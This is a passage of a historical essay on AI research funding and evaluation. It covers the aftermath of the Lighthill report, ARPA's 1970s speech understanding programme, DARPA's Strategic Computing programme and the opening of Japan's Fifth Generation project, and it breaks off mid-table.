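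McCarthy made the same objection to Lighthill's categories. He wanted to study the structure of problems regardless of who or what solves them, since chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. In response to the example of the landing system, he pointed out that it relied on radio signals and a clear, straight runway, whereas a pilot landing on a dirt strip would have to find it by eye and might have to avoid cows. Michie compared robots to the wind tunnels that aircraft designers use. He argued that aerodynamics, rather than the building of wind tunnels, links aeroplanes to the study of birds, and AI researchers hoped to find an equivalent theory.

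Longuet-Higgins agreed with Lighthill that AI was valuable mainly for what it revealed about human thought. He disagreed only about the importance of studying the brain's physical structure, and proposed calling the wider subject "cognitive science", the name it still has. Needham thought AI researchers were claiming credit for ideas from elsewhere, including machine translation. He also gave the most useful advice to a funder, writing that AI was too mixed a collection of activities for a single policy, and that it would be disastrous either to condemn all of it or to give all of it privileged access to money.

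Critics of the report also saw problems in the field. McCarthy described a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and he judged AI only moderately successful so far. Sutherland was harsher about Britain, where he thought there was little first-class basic AI research and much of the work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. Michie disputed this and cited an American researcher's favourable assessment of Edinburgh.

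Sutherland advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once, because too few people could use it well. He wanted the Council to send good young researchers to the United States, buy an American computer that could run the latest software, and support any researcher of real ability for five to seven years. His plan would have restructured British AI research on a small budget, much like John Pierce's plan for computational linguistics after the ALPAC report. Sutherland wanted to train people because British work was poor, whereas Lighthill saw poor results worldwide and expected the subject to dissolve.

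### What the Council cut

AI textbooks often report that the British government responded by ending support for AI research at all but two or three universities. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019) remembers a "drastic reduction" in funding in Britain and across the world. He saw the British cuts himself, having arrived at Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain quickly disappeared. Howe describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics that lasted a decade, with a smaller effect in the United States.

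The textbook version makes the cut sound larger than it probably was. Edinburgh and Sussex were the two main centres before the report, so the Council would have had few other large groups to drop when it limited its support to two or three universities. AI research continued, as Chilton Computing notes, although nobody mounted another major effort until 1982. Howe, Bushell and Chilton Computing give no yearly totals for the Council's AI grants before and after 1973, and without them we cannot tell whether the Council cut its spending or only declined to increase it. The American computers and the larger programme that Michie wanted would have cost much more than the Council was already spending.

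It is also hard to say how much of the decline Lighthill caused. The Council's committees made the decisions, and his report may have given them a reason for what they already wanted to do. Lam thought nobody could test whether AI would have thrived without Lighthill. He pointed out that American companies were complaining of an AI winter by 1990, when annual sales had reached a few hundred million dollars at most instead of the $4 billion some analysts had predicted. This shows that AI could disappoint people without Lighthill's influence, but it is weak evidence about university research in the 1970s.

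A loss of confidence can damage a field even if its grants fall only a little, because students and universities react to it too. The British case resembles machine translation after the ALPAC report in this respect, though Lighthill's report was much harsher about basic research than ALPAC's.

### Edinburgh after the report

The University of Edinburgh set up its own review under Norman Feather, one of its professors, whose committee consulted widely and reported in 1974. The university then created a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and put Michie in a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit, which lasted until 1977 according to *AI & Robotics @ Edinburgh* (Tate, 2022). Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex and Gregory had already gone, so within a few years of the report none of the three founders worked in the main department.

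Robotics suffered most. Howe, who led the new department from 1977, lists its main subjects over the next decade as automated reasoning, models of thinking, children's learning and the theory of computation, but not robotics, although Freddy II had only just become able to assemble objects. The department also lost many of its links between computing and the study of the brain, which had been the reason for bringing the founders together. Lighthill had predicted that AI would split along this line, and his report helped cause the split at Edinburgh.

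Other work flourished. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a logic-based programming language that influenced Japanese researchers in the 1980s. Bundy showed how a program could reason about its own search for the solution to a mathematical problem, which was one answer to the combinatorial explosion. The department also began to teach undergraduates, which its predecessors had not done. James Fleck, whose 1982 study of British AI is one of Agar's sources, thought that Edinburgh's concentration on research and all the publicity it received had annoyed departments with heavy teaching loads.

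In November 1982 Lighthill wrote that his report had "greatly helped" AI at Edinburgh. He said that earlier difficulties had driven out Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, but that the university had since been able to reorganise, and the main work was going well with Michie sidelined. He claimed that the university's principal, John Burnett, would confirm this and that a former principal, Michael Swann, had held the same view. Lighthill had an interest in thinking so, but Howe also describes serious discord before the report and notable achievements after it. The new structure probably was an improvement. But the university's own review designed it, and the university could have adopted it without anyone condemning robotics or basic AI research across the whole country.

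### The cost of rebuilding

By the time Lighthill wrote that letter, the Council had changed its mind and added engineering to its name. In September 1982 it held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", programs that use stored expert knowledge to solve problems. The new label covered much of what people had previously called AI. A month later, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer completed a review of British AI research and recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Lighthill had consulted both men ten years earlier, and Needham had supported his conclusions in print.

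The government included knowledge-based systems in the Alvey programme, which it launched in 1983 to bring companies and universities together on information technology, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Edinburgh's staff numbers are a better guide to the harm done by Lighthill's report than Alvey's total budget, because the programme covered much more than AI and Britain would probably have wanted an answer to Japan anyway. With Alvey's help, Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academics to 15. It set up a robotics group that worked on automated assembly, the task Freddy II had performed ten years before. Alvey also gave Edinburgh five years of major funding for a system to recognise continuous speech, although Lighthill had considered earlier spending on that goal wasted.

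Funding could not immediately produce experienced researchers. Sutherland had warned of a shortage of trained people in 1972, and it lasted through the following decade. Edinburgh launched a master's degree in knowledge-based systems in 1983, which soon produced 40 to 50 graduates a year, but Karen Sparck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, raised the same problem in 1990. Her university had about 25 graduate students in biology for every one in AI, and she thought it took a long time to build up enough researchers to make advances and consolidate them.

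## ARPA's speech understanding programme

ALPAC and Lighthill both chose their tests after the funders had spent the money, but ARPA, as DARPA was called until 1972, chose its tests in advance when it began funding research on computers that could understand speech. In 1971 it adopted numerical targets and gave researchers five years to reach them. A system called Harpy met the targets in September 1976. ARPA ended the programme anyway, and did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

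### Pierce's letter

John Pierce, ALPAC's chairman, attacked speech recognition in an October 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program* quotes the letter. Pierce compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline", and wrote that most people who built recognisers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He argued that a recogniser would remain very limited until it understood speech almost as well as a native speaker does.

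Pierce was a senior manager at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where researchers had built machines in the 1950s that recognised spoken digits. Most of the laboratory's work on speech recognition stopped after the letter and resumed only after he left in 1971. He had no authority over ARPA. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) reports that Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, started the speech programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee that Pierce chaired.

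The programme's design partly answered Pierce's technical point, because its systems were supposed to use grammar and meaning to identify unclear sounds. An early experiment suggested that this could work. People reading speech from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, got about a quarter of the sounds wrong. But they identified 96% of the words when a computer listed the words that fitted their partial readings and they could consider which ones made sense together.

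### The 1971 targets

Roberts first wanted a system that could understand 10,000 words from any speaker, in real time and despite noise, within three years. He put this to a study group chaired by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University. William Woods, a member of the group, recalled at a workshop four years later that it had called the goal impossible, but had said it would have a good chance with five years and easier conditions (Science Applications, Inc., *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop*, 1975).

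*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, lists the final targets. A system had to accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room. It needed a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but the grammar could be highly artificial and the subject narrow. Semantic errors, in which the system misunderstood what the speaker wanted, had to occur in fewer than 10% of sentences. Processing could take a few times as long as the speech itself on a computer running 100 million instructions per second. The group promised only "a moderate chance of success".

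ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, and Roberts intended to follow this with another five-year programme. The targets did not require ARPA to do anything, whether a team met or missed them, so they were not an exit criterion.

### What the teams built

Three teams were still building complete systems in 1975. Carnegie Mellon was building one to retrieve documents, and the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) was building one to plan travel. The System Development Corporation (SDC) and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) were working together on one to answer questions about 265 warships. Smaller groups studied the sounds and rhythm of speech.

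Carnegie Mellon built several systems and discarded some of them. In Hearsay-II, separate programs for sounds, words or grammar put their guesses on a shared "blackboard", where other programs could use them. Harpy, mainly the work of a doctoral student, Bruce Lowerre, was simpler. Its designers combined all its knowledge into a single network in advance, which took 13 hours of computing. Each path through the network represented a permitted sentence. Harpy followed many paths at once as it processed speech, and dropped those that matched the sound much worse than the best one.

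Raj Reddy, who led the university's speech research, compared Harpy with the targets. His main figures, with some from KubeDojo, are:

| 1971 target | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Many cooperative speakers | Three men and two women |
| Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Slight tuning for each speaker | 20 to 30 sentences from each |
| 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
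| Under 10% semantic error | 5% |
| About 300 million instructions per second of speech | 28 million |

Harpy met the computing target easily, but it ran on a slow machine and took 80 times as long as the speech, or four minutes for a three-second sentence.

No other system clearly met the targets. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports semantic error rates for Hearsay-II of 16% with Harpy's grammar and 26% with a richer one. Erman and his colleagues later wrote that Hearsay-II interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly, so whether it came close to the targets depends on the test. Dennis Klatt, an MIT speech scientist who had served on the study group, reported in a 1977 review of the programme that BBN's system understood 44% of its test sentences and SDC's 24%. SRI and SDC never tested their joint system, and SDC entered one of its own.

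### Why a thousand words can be easy

A grammar limits which words can come next, so a recogniser rarely has to choose from its whole vocabulary. Erman and colleagues give an example with the seven words "please", "help", "show", "me", "us", "everything" and "something". These could form 2,744 strings of three or four words, but the grammar allows only six sentences, including "please help me" and "please show us something". The recogniser never has to choose between more than two words at a time.

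A task's branching factor is the average number of words that could come next. At the 1975 workshop, Reddy showed that a task with 411 words had a branching factor of about 13, so it was easier by this measure than a 37-word vocabulary without any grammar, which had a branching factor of 37. Researchers at IBM later called vocabulary size "practically useless" as a measure of difficulty.

If each wrong word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the sound better than the right one, the machine chooses correctly among b possible words with probability 0.999^(b − 1). The table shows how often it would get one word right, and how often it would get every word right in a six-word sentence.

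| Possible words at each point | One word right | Six-word sentence right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 95% |
| 33 | 97% | 83% |
| 195 | 82% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.2% |

Real errors are less regular, because some words sound much more alike than others. But Klatt gave branching factors of roughly 33 for Harpy and 195 for BBN's system, and the same imaginary machine would fall from 83% at the first to 31% at the second. BBN's poor score may therefore reflect its task more than its engineering. Klatt accepted that Harpy had met the targets, but the teams had used different tasks, speakers and numbers of sentences, so nobody could say how much better Harpy was.

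The study group had foreseen this danger, and in 1971 it asked for public data so that people could compare systems. ARPA later tried to give the teams a second task that they would all share, but it dropped the idea when the programme's budget fell by 20%, and so lost its best chance of learning which approach worked. Ten months before the final tests, there was still no test plan. Major David Carlstrom, the programme manager, said he would not know where to find the time to write one.

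### What ARPA thought it was buying

ARPA's speech understanding teams were still at work in 1976, though popular histories of AI often say the agency cancelled the contract in 1974. In these accounts, ARPA believed researchers had promised a system that could take commands from a pilot, and felt cheated when it discovered that the system understood only sentences in a fixed form. The written targets specified a quiet room and an artificial grammar, but some managers may still have expected more than the targets required. The National Research Council found that some of ARPA's research managers thought the programme had failed.

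Potential military users were not enthusiastic either. Bruno Beek of the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center told the workshop that his group could not find an application for the research or justify using it. Others already had simpler machines that recognised isolated words or short phrases. The Navy was testing one with about 45 set phrases to train air traffic controllers, and reported that it recognised 95% to 100% of them. Carlstrom complained that ARPA's management saw his programme as just another machine of this kind.

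ARPA also needed its research to look useful to the armed forces. The Mansfield amendment of 1969 restricted the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" military use. Congress softened the wording a year later, but the pressure to show military relevance remained. The amendment helps to explain why ARPA told the teams to choose more military subjects. Carlstrom regretted the money the change cost and admitted that the teams had received conflicting instructions. The amendment cannot by itself explain why the programme ended, because ARPA started the programme two years after Congress passed it.

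George Heilmeier, an engineer from the electronics company RCA, became ARPA's director in 1975. He expected every proposal to state its aims in plain language, describe current methods and their limits, and explain what was new in its approach and why it should succeed. It also had to answer "who cares?" and say what difference success would make. Finally, it had to set out the risks, the cost, the time needed, and the midterm and final "exams" that would show whether the work was succeeding. The speech programme had such tests in its 1971 targets, but the workshop shows that it had only a weak answer to "who cares?"

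### Who refused the second five years

Neither the National Research Council nor the minutes name the official who refused the follow-on programme. Heilmeier ran the agency, so he probably approved the decision or at least accepted it, but neither source shows that he personally rejected the programme after seeing Harpy's results.

The minutes show that ARPA had planned a cut before it had any results. In November 1975 Carlstrom said the programme would end in another year and the 1977 budget was already set, with less money for speech. He hoped his managers might support an "aggressive" speech programme in 1978. A brilliant demonstration might have helped him, but the 1977 cut was decided too early for a poor one to have caused it.

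Participants later disagreed about the reasons. J. C. R. Licklider, who had run ARPA's computing office, said that the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Others blamed ARPA for imposing short-term milestones on a young field. Neither explanation quite fits Harpy, which reached its milestones and could be demonstrated, though too slowly to impress visitors. Donald Christy, a Navy researcher, also warned the workshop that if the teams succeeded, funders would ask why they still needed research money.

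Some of the work outlasted ARPA's funding. Researchers used Hearsay-II's blackboard design in other fields, including the study of protein structure. Carlstrom had wanted to spend a year examining what the teams had built, and a few years later Robert Kahn, by then head of the computing office, funded a review of the programme that led to two reports. The review cost little and preserved what the teams had learned, but it could not keep them together. IBM also continued its own research without money from ARPA.

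### Charles Wayne's common test

ARPA, now called DARPA, returned to speech recognition in 1984 as part of its Strategic Computing programme. KubeDojo credits Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, with rebuilding the funding around shared evaluation. Because of the dispute over the 1976 tests, DARPA and the researchers agreed in advance how to measure the results. The teams all worked on the same tasks with the same recordings. The National Bureau of Standards, a government agency that was not competing for the money, helped run annual tests on material the teams had not trained on.

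One of the first common tasks, Resource Management, used questions about naval ships and a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, as in 1971. This time everyone knew how hard the task was, because the organisers published a grammar that allowed about 60 words at each point in a sentence.

This arrangement addressed Pierce's complaint about untrustworthy engineers. A manager who could not judge the science could still see whether error rates were falling, and a team could not make its results look better by choosing an easier grammar or speakers who were easier to recognise. A bad result also threatened the programme less, because it showed that one method was worse than another. Harpy had given ARPA one impressive number after five years, whereas yearly tests gave managers a series of results to show their superiors. The tests still did not show that anyone needed the technology, but laboratories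 that DARPA did not fund, including Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI, also took part, which suggests that researchers found the tests useful for their own purposes.

The National Research Council notes that shared tests also led teams to rapidly adopt whatever had worked best, which may have reduced the range of approaches they tried. This was the main objection to the tests, and critics saw it as a sign that DARPA was losing interest in basic research. A new idea usually does worse at first than a method people have refined for years, so a team that has to report a score every year has a reason to abandon the new idea.

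One example from the earlier programme is James Baker's Dragon system at Carnegie Mellon, which treated speech as a sequence of hidden states linked by probabilities, an approach known as a hidden Markov model. By November 1975 it recognised only 31% of sentences with a 194-word vocabulary, and took 122 times as long as the speech itself to process it. Harpy borrowed Dragon's network but dropped the probabilities that linked the states, and easily outperformed it. Yet hidden Markov models became the standard method in the 1980s. Baker and his wife Janet had taken their ideas to IBM in 1975, and in 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which won its first DARPA speech contract in 1986. A yearly test in the mid-1970s would probably have ranked Dragon well below Harpy, and the approach survived partly because IBM paid for it.

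## DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

The speech recognition contracts of 1984 were a small part of Strategic Computing, a ten-year DARPA programme to build intelligent machines. By 1987 the programme was funding 153 projects at 91 institutions, on everything from computer chips to a driverless vehicle. From then on DARPA cut back the AI research, moved the most successful part of the work into another programme, and never told Congress whether Strategic Computing had succeeded.

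DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman to write a history of the programme, then withdrew its support before they had finished. According to their book, *Strategic Computing* (2002), Howard Frank, who by then ran the agency's computing office, thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use a critical one against it. The historians never got complete access to the agency's records, and found better documents in the attics and garages of former employees.

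### Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's time lines

Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office when the programme began, believed that the cuts of the 1970s had left good researchers short of money. He thought chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that military uses would follow if DARPA paid for all three, though he could not say which uses or when. He liked to compare research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose leaders could not have described the American West before they crossed it.

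Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, shared Kahn's hopes but had to find the money. He learned from private talks with members of Congress that they would want a clear, hard-hitting proposal before they approved $600 million or $700 million. Kahn's draft of May 1983 asked for $689 million for the first phase, including $130.5 million for military applications. Cooper still thought it would not persuade Congress. When Kahn went into hospital for surgery that September, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly arrived from Xerox, rewrite it. Kahn found the new version "inflammatory" but agreed to supply the dates and targets Cooper wanted, on condition that nobody's name appeared on the plan.

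The final plan, of October 1983, promised an application to each of the armed services. The Army would get the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which would scout enemy territory without a driver. The Air Force would get the Pilot's Associate, a computer that advised a pilot in flight. The Navy would get a system to help commanders manage a battle. All three depended on AI software that needed much faster computers, which needed better chips. Fear of Japan's rival computer project helped persuade Congress to support the plan.

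The plan included two diagrams. Kahn's was a pyramid with chips near the bottom and machine intelligence at the top, and he expected progress in the lower layers to lead to progress in the higher ones. Cooper's was a set of timelines running to 1993, in which the applications determined what the rest of the programme had to deliver. The land vehicle, for example, was to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The planners calculated that it would need an expert system (a program that applies rules collected from human specialists) that could process 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems managed 50 to 100. The vehicle's vision software would need at least 250 times the computing speed then available.

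Roland and Shiman regard the two diagrams as incompatible. The programme would succeed by Kahn's standard if it trained researchers and gave them better tools, even if the vehicle never drove off-road, but Cooper's standard required it to produce the vehicle. DARPA had justified the programme to Congress by Cooper's standard, while many of its managers kept choosing projects by Kahn's. Managers could drop a vision team after its first two years, but nobody had defined a result that would end the programme itself.

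### The vehicle that had to perform

Clinton Kelly, who organised the applications, wanted the land vehicle's schedule to pressure the researchers. He asked vision specialists what they could achieve and by when, found their answers too cautious and, as he recalled, "added twenty percent". They protested, and he settled for something in between.

In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta $10.6 million to build the vehicle and incorporate the vision researchers' work. The first of those researchers received their contracts only in January 1985, and some waited until 1986. But DARPA scheduled an additional demonstration for May 1985, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. Martin Marietta therefore had to show a working vehicle before most of the researchers who were to supply its software had started.

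The vehicle passed its test, driving 1,016 metres along a paved road in just under 18 minutes, a slow walking pace. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. The rules allowed it to drive blind for up to a quarter of the distance. The work became much harder after the test. Shadows, asphalt patches, tracked-in dirt and the low autumn sun all confused the software. One road-following method had worked in the laboratory but failed outdoors, another assumed that the ground was flat, and a third could not handle curves.

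The demonstrations did expose such problems, which laboratory tests had missed. But Martin Marietta could not risk failing in public, so its engineers chose cautious methods that would pass the next test. DARPA then added a yearly preview before each main demonstration. In the two months before one of these events, the company ran more than 400 tests. University researchers were meant to test their own software on the vehicle, but it was seldom available, and the company's computers did not run the operating system that most of the researchers used.

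Carnegie Mellon University therefore asked for its own vehicle. Its researchers converted a van, which they called Navlab, and in early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second. Nobody expected it to impress visitors, so the researchers could take more risks with it.

By November 1987 Martin Marietta's vehicle could steer around plastic dustbins and average 14 kilometres an hour on a road, faster than its target of 10. A review panel visited the site soon afterwards. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the effort "too much demo-driven", and said they spent much of their time "shopping" for existing techniques. Kanade's university had a competing vehicle, but the test schedule supports his criticism. DARPA dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a shared test bed, but few used it. The Army had never shown much interest, and one officer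 complained that the vehicle was an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million.

The Navy's project went better. DARPA installed early versions of the software in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, where naval staff tried them on real data and asked for changes. By 1987 one system did in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours. The Navy's technical problem was easier, because planning from ship records is simpler than recognising a road, but the project also had users who wanted the result and could judge it without a public demonstration.

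### Schwartz and the surfers

Congress reduced military research spending in late 1985 and then passed a law that forced automatic cuts across the government. These decisions led to the programme's first serious cuts, which had little to do with its results. Between January and July 1986, the computing office's share of Strategic Computing fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million. The budget for computer architecture, the design of new kinds of machine, fell most, from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. AI's budget fell by less than $2 million and had recovered by the following year.

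Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over the computing office in the autumn of 1987 and reversed these priorities. He believed that DARPA was too small to force a technology into existence. An IBM official had told him that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframe computers. Schwartz wanted the agency to behave like a surfer, who watches for a good wave and rides it, rather than a swimmer who picks a distant point and struggles towards it against the current.

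Schwartz thought parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once, was such a wave. He thought AI lacked the basic ideas that more money could develop, though he did not think it impossible. He had argued that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks and showed no general principles, so spending more on them would not get the field to its goals.

Schwartz's reviews were brief. On one trip he sat at the end of a hotel dining hall and gave each contractor fifteen minutes or less to justify its funding. Richard Fikes, who led research at the software company IntelliCorp, found this "Kafkaesque". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon presented measurements of their progress in speech, language and navigation, and Schwartz told them he "didn't see any new ideas". But the expert systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum felt that Schwartz had treated him fairly.

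Schwartz's question was reasonable, but the 1983 plan had called for measured performance, so the contractors had prepared to be judged on that instead. He also had a personal interest, having helped design a parallel computer at New York University and applied to Strategic Computing for money to develop it.

Roland and Shiman give these figures for the computing office, which include some money from outside Strategic Computing:

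| Area | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All AI and robotics | $47 million in 1987 | Under $31 million in 1989 |
| Basic AI research | $30.6 million planned | $21.8 million |
| Expert systems | $5.2 million in 1988 | $3 million in 1990 |

Schwartz spared some AI work. He gave more money to speech recognition, which had common tests, and to Navlab, partly because of Kanade's reputation. He kept a battle-planning project that the Army liked and would soon take over. He also started small programmes in machine learning and neural networks, the methods behind today's AI.

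Schwartz's doubts about expert systems proved sound. Two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, tried and failed to build tools that anyone could use to make an expert system for any purpose. In 1992 Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led Teknowledge's research, wrote that the field still had no theory of how to make such systems much larger without losing track of how they worked. Paying for more general tools would probably have been a false continuation. It was harder to justify cutting basic AI research on the same grounds, because Schwartz himself said that the field needed new ideas. Craig Fields, who became DARPA's director in 1989, restored much of that money for 1991, although he had earlier pressed Schwartz to cut more.

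### Those who lost their funding

Schwartz let Teknowledge's and IntelliCorp's contracts continue, but told the companies to expect less than full funding and nothing after 1990. Teknowledge closed its research division, went back to consulting and merged with another firm. Fikes left IntelliCorp for Stanford in October 1987 to find steadier funding. Without him, the company's researchers each worked on their own part of the tool and never joined the parts together. Both companies survived by writing custom software, while most of the AI firms founded around the same time failed. Conrad Bock, who worked on IntelliCorp's tool, said the experience had been as good as a doctorate.

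In the cuts of 1986, Stephen Squires, who managed the architecture work, chose to end some projects completely so that others could continue at nearly full strength. Columbia University lost support for two experimental parallel computers. AT&T developed one of the Columbia designs further, and a later version, used aboard a Navy submarine, analysed target movements more than six times faster than other methods. Carnegie Mellon received one vehicle, though it had hoped for up to five, some of them for other universities.

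In 1988 DARPA estimated that Strategic Computing had helped students earn 120 master's degrees and 100 doctorates, but nobody seems to have counted the students whose projects closed.

### An ending without a verdict

Squires had become convinced that parallel computers could reach a trillion operations a second. Most customers for such machines were scientists and engineers with enormous calculations to do, such as weather forecasts, so he no longer needed AI to justify them. In 1989 he drafted a plan, which DARPA never released, for a second phase of Strategic Computing. In it, machine intelligence lost its own place in the pyramid and became a branch of software.

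DARPA published no annual report on the programme after 1988. When Fields testified about the agency's budget in March 1990, he did not mention Strategic Computing by name. A government-wide programme in high-performance computing, which Congress put into law in December 1991, absorbed the work on parallel machines but not the work on AI. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, after spending just over $1 billion. A month earlier, the General Accounting Office, a congressional watchdog, had criticised DARPA for favouring two computer makers and neglecting software. Congress did not ask whether the promises made in 1983 had been kept. Roland and Shiman think Congress should require a review after any programme of this size.

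Such a review would have found results that varied widely from one part of the programme to another:

| Part of the programme | 1983 target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel computers | 1,000 processors in one machine by 1987 | About 65,000 simple processors in 1987 |
| Speech recognition | 10,000 words in an office, 500 in a noisy place | 10,000 words by the end, but noise still a problem in 1990 |
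| Expert systems | Cooperating systems with 30,000 rules | Custom systems for single tasks |
| Land vehicle | Up to 60 km/h across country | Average of 14 km/h on a road |
| Pilot's Associate | Advice to a pilot in flight | Demonstrations only |
| Naval battle management | Five planning systems for the Pacific Fleet | Two in regular use |

The parts of the programme did not combine as planned. Faster computers arrived, but the general AI software meant to run on them did not, and the applications teams had to use whatever was available when they started. Even the success in parallel computing was limited, because the machines were very hard to program for most tasks. Thinking Machines, one of the two makers DARPA had favoured, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

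### Did DART pay for everything?

DARPA's defenders can point to DART, a tool for planning military transport, as a counterexample. Planners had needed days or weeks to work out which ships and aircraft should carry which units, and DART cut this to hours. The military used it in 1990 to plan the move of an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, said that DART had repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI within months. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, quotes this claim and remarks that it may reflect the cost of war and the state of military planning as much as it reflects AI.

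Reis had an obvious interest in the claim, and the review gives no calculation behind it. DART is still good evidence that expert systems could be valuable. DARPA began the project after Schwartz had left, under Barry Boehm, a successor who had arrived sceptical of AI and changed his mind. But DART did one well-defined job, as Schwartz thought expert systems could, so it does little to support the original plan for a general tool.

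### Who was right about the programme

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed because its managers could not connect its parts. The office's director changed repeatedly, and each one had a different idea of how to run it. Yet they also think the money was probably as well spent as in any government research programme, and better than in most. They credit Kahn's approach of supporting a broad range of research, since the programme ended up going where the technology allowed.

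*ARPA and SCI* takes that last point further and argues that the managers hardly mattered. On this account, vision and expert systems failed because computers were too slow and the methods did not work, and no reorganisation could have changed that. This explains why the land vehicle fell short of its 1983 target better than it explains Martin Marietta's crowded test schedule, which DARPA could have changed at any time. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, accepts that the programme produced useful results but thinks they were small for a billion dollars, and blames DARPA for promising too much.

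More favourable accounts judge the programme by what researchers learned. Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, credit DARPA with decades of support that turned the study of how machines store and use knowledge into a field of its own, and count Strategic Computing's expert-system tools as part of that. Fikes, who had to defend IntelliCorp's contract in the dining hall, knows the work well and has reason to value it. The Good Science Project defends the Pilot's Associate, whose software took 180 minutes to work through a 30-minute simulated flight in 1988. The planners had expected faster computers to close that gap, and they were right about how quickly computers would improve.

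But the later history of the Pilot's Associate supports the critics of Cooper's approach. After the successful test in 1988, DARPA told the Air Force to stop experimenting and deliver a product for an existing aircraft. The engineers switched to safer methods, as Martin Marietta's engineers had. Officials declared the final demonstration in 1992 a success, but Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, said the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive".

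Navlab lasted longer than either of these applications. Carnegie Mellon had five Navlab vehicles by 1995, and *ARPA and SCI* traces DARPA's later races for self-driving cars partly to the programme's work on driverless vehicles. That work might have ended in 1988 if Carnegie Mellon had depended on Martin Marietta's vehicle.

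## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had helped to frighten Congress into funding Strategic Computing, ended much more calmly than its American rival. It ran from 1982 to 1993, a year longer than the planned ten. The Japanese government spent about 54 billion yen on it, which Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts to $417 million. The government then paid for two more years so that others could use the results. The project met its main technical target, but by then few people outside it wanted the machines it had built.

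### Computers that would reason

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry had long helped Japanese companies catch up with foreign computer makers. By 1979 they had largely caught up, and the ministry wanted Japan to develop its own technology. It set up a committee, which met well over a hundred times before the project began. People usually counted computer generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to very large integrated circuits. The committee wanted the fifth generation to work differently, using many processors at once to draw conclusions from stored knowledge.

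Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993) reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of the project's research centre. The committee wanted a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, when the best systems managed about 40,000. The early plans also covered speech, images and everyday language.

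The committee chose logic programming as the basis for everything. The programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out the answers. Two lines of Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, show the idea:

```
teaches(sato, physics).
knows(Person, Subject) :- teaches(Person, Subject).
```

The first line means that Sato teaches physics, and the second means that anyone who teaches a subject knows it. A user can ask who knows physics, or what Sato knows. The computer answers either question by matching it to the rule and then to the fact, although the programmer gave no instructions for finding the answer. Each match is roughly one inference. With thousands of rules, many processors could in principle follow different ones at the same time.

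Prolog was a poor fit for such machines because it tries one rule after another and goes back when one fails. In 1985 Kazunori Ueda designed Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), a language in which each rule carries a test. The computer commits to a rule whose test succeeds and drops the others, so one processor can use another's results without the risk that they will be undone. The project based its main language, KL1, on GHC. Furukawa considered GHC the project's most important achievement, but KL1 lacked Prolog's automatic search for answers. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the language, suggests that the designers hoped to restore this search later, but they never did. David Warren, the developer of Edinburgh Prolog, argued that there was little reason to keep a language close to logic if it lacked this search (Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*).

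### Stages and borrowed engineers

The ministry and several companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. The ministry paid for all the research and negotiated each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance:

| Fiscal years | Aim | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | Basic technologies | 8 billion yen |
| 1985–88 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | 22 billion yen |
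| 1989–91 | Complete prototype | 21 billion yen |
| 1992 | Extra year for evaluation and improvement | 3.6 billion yen |

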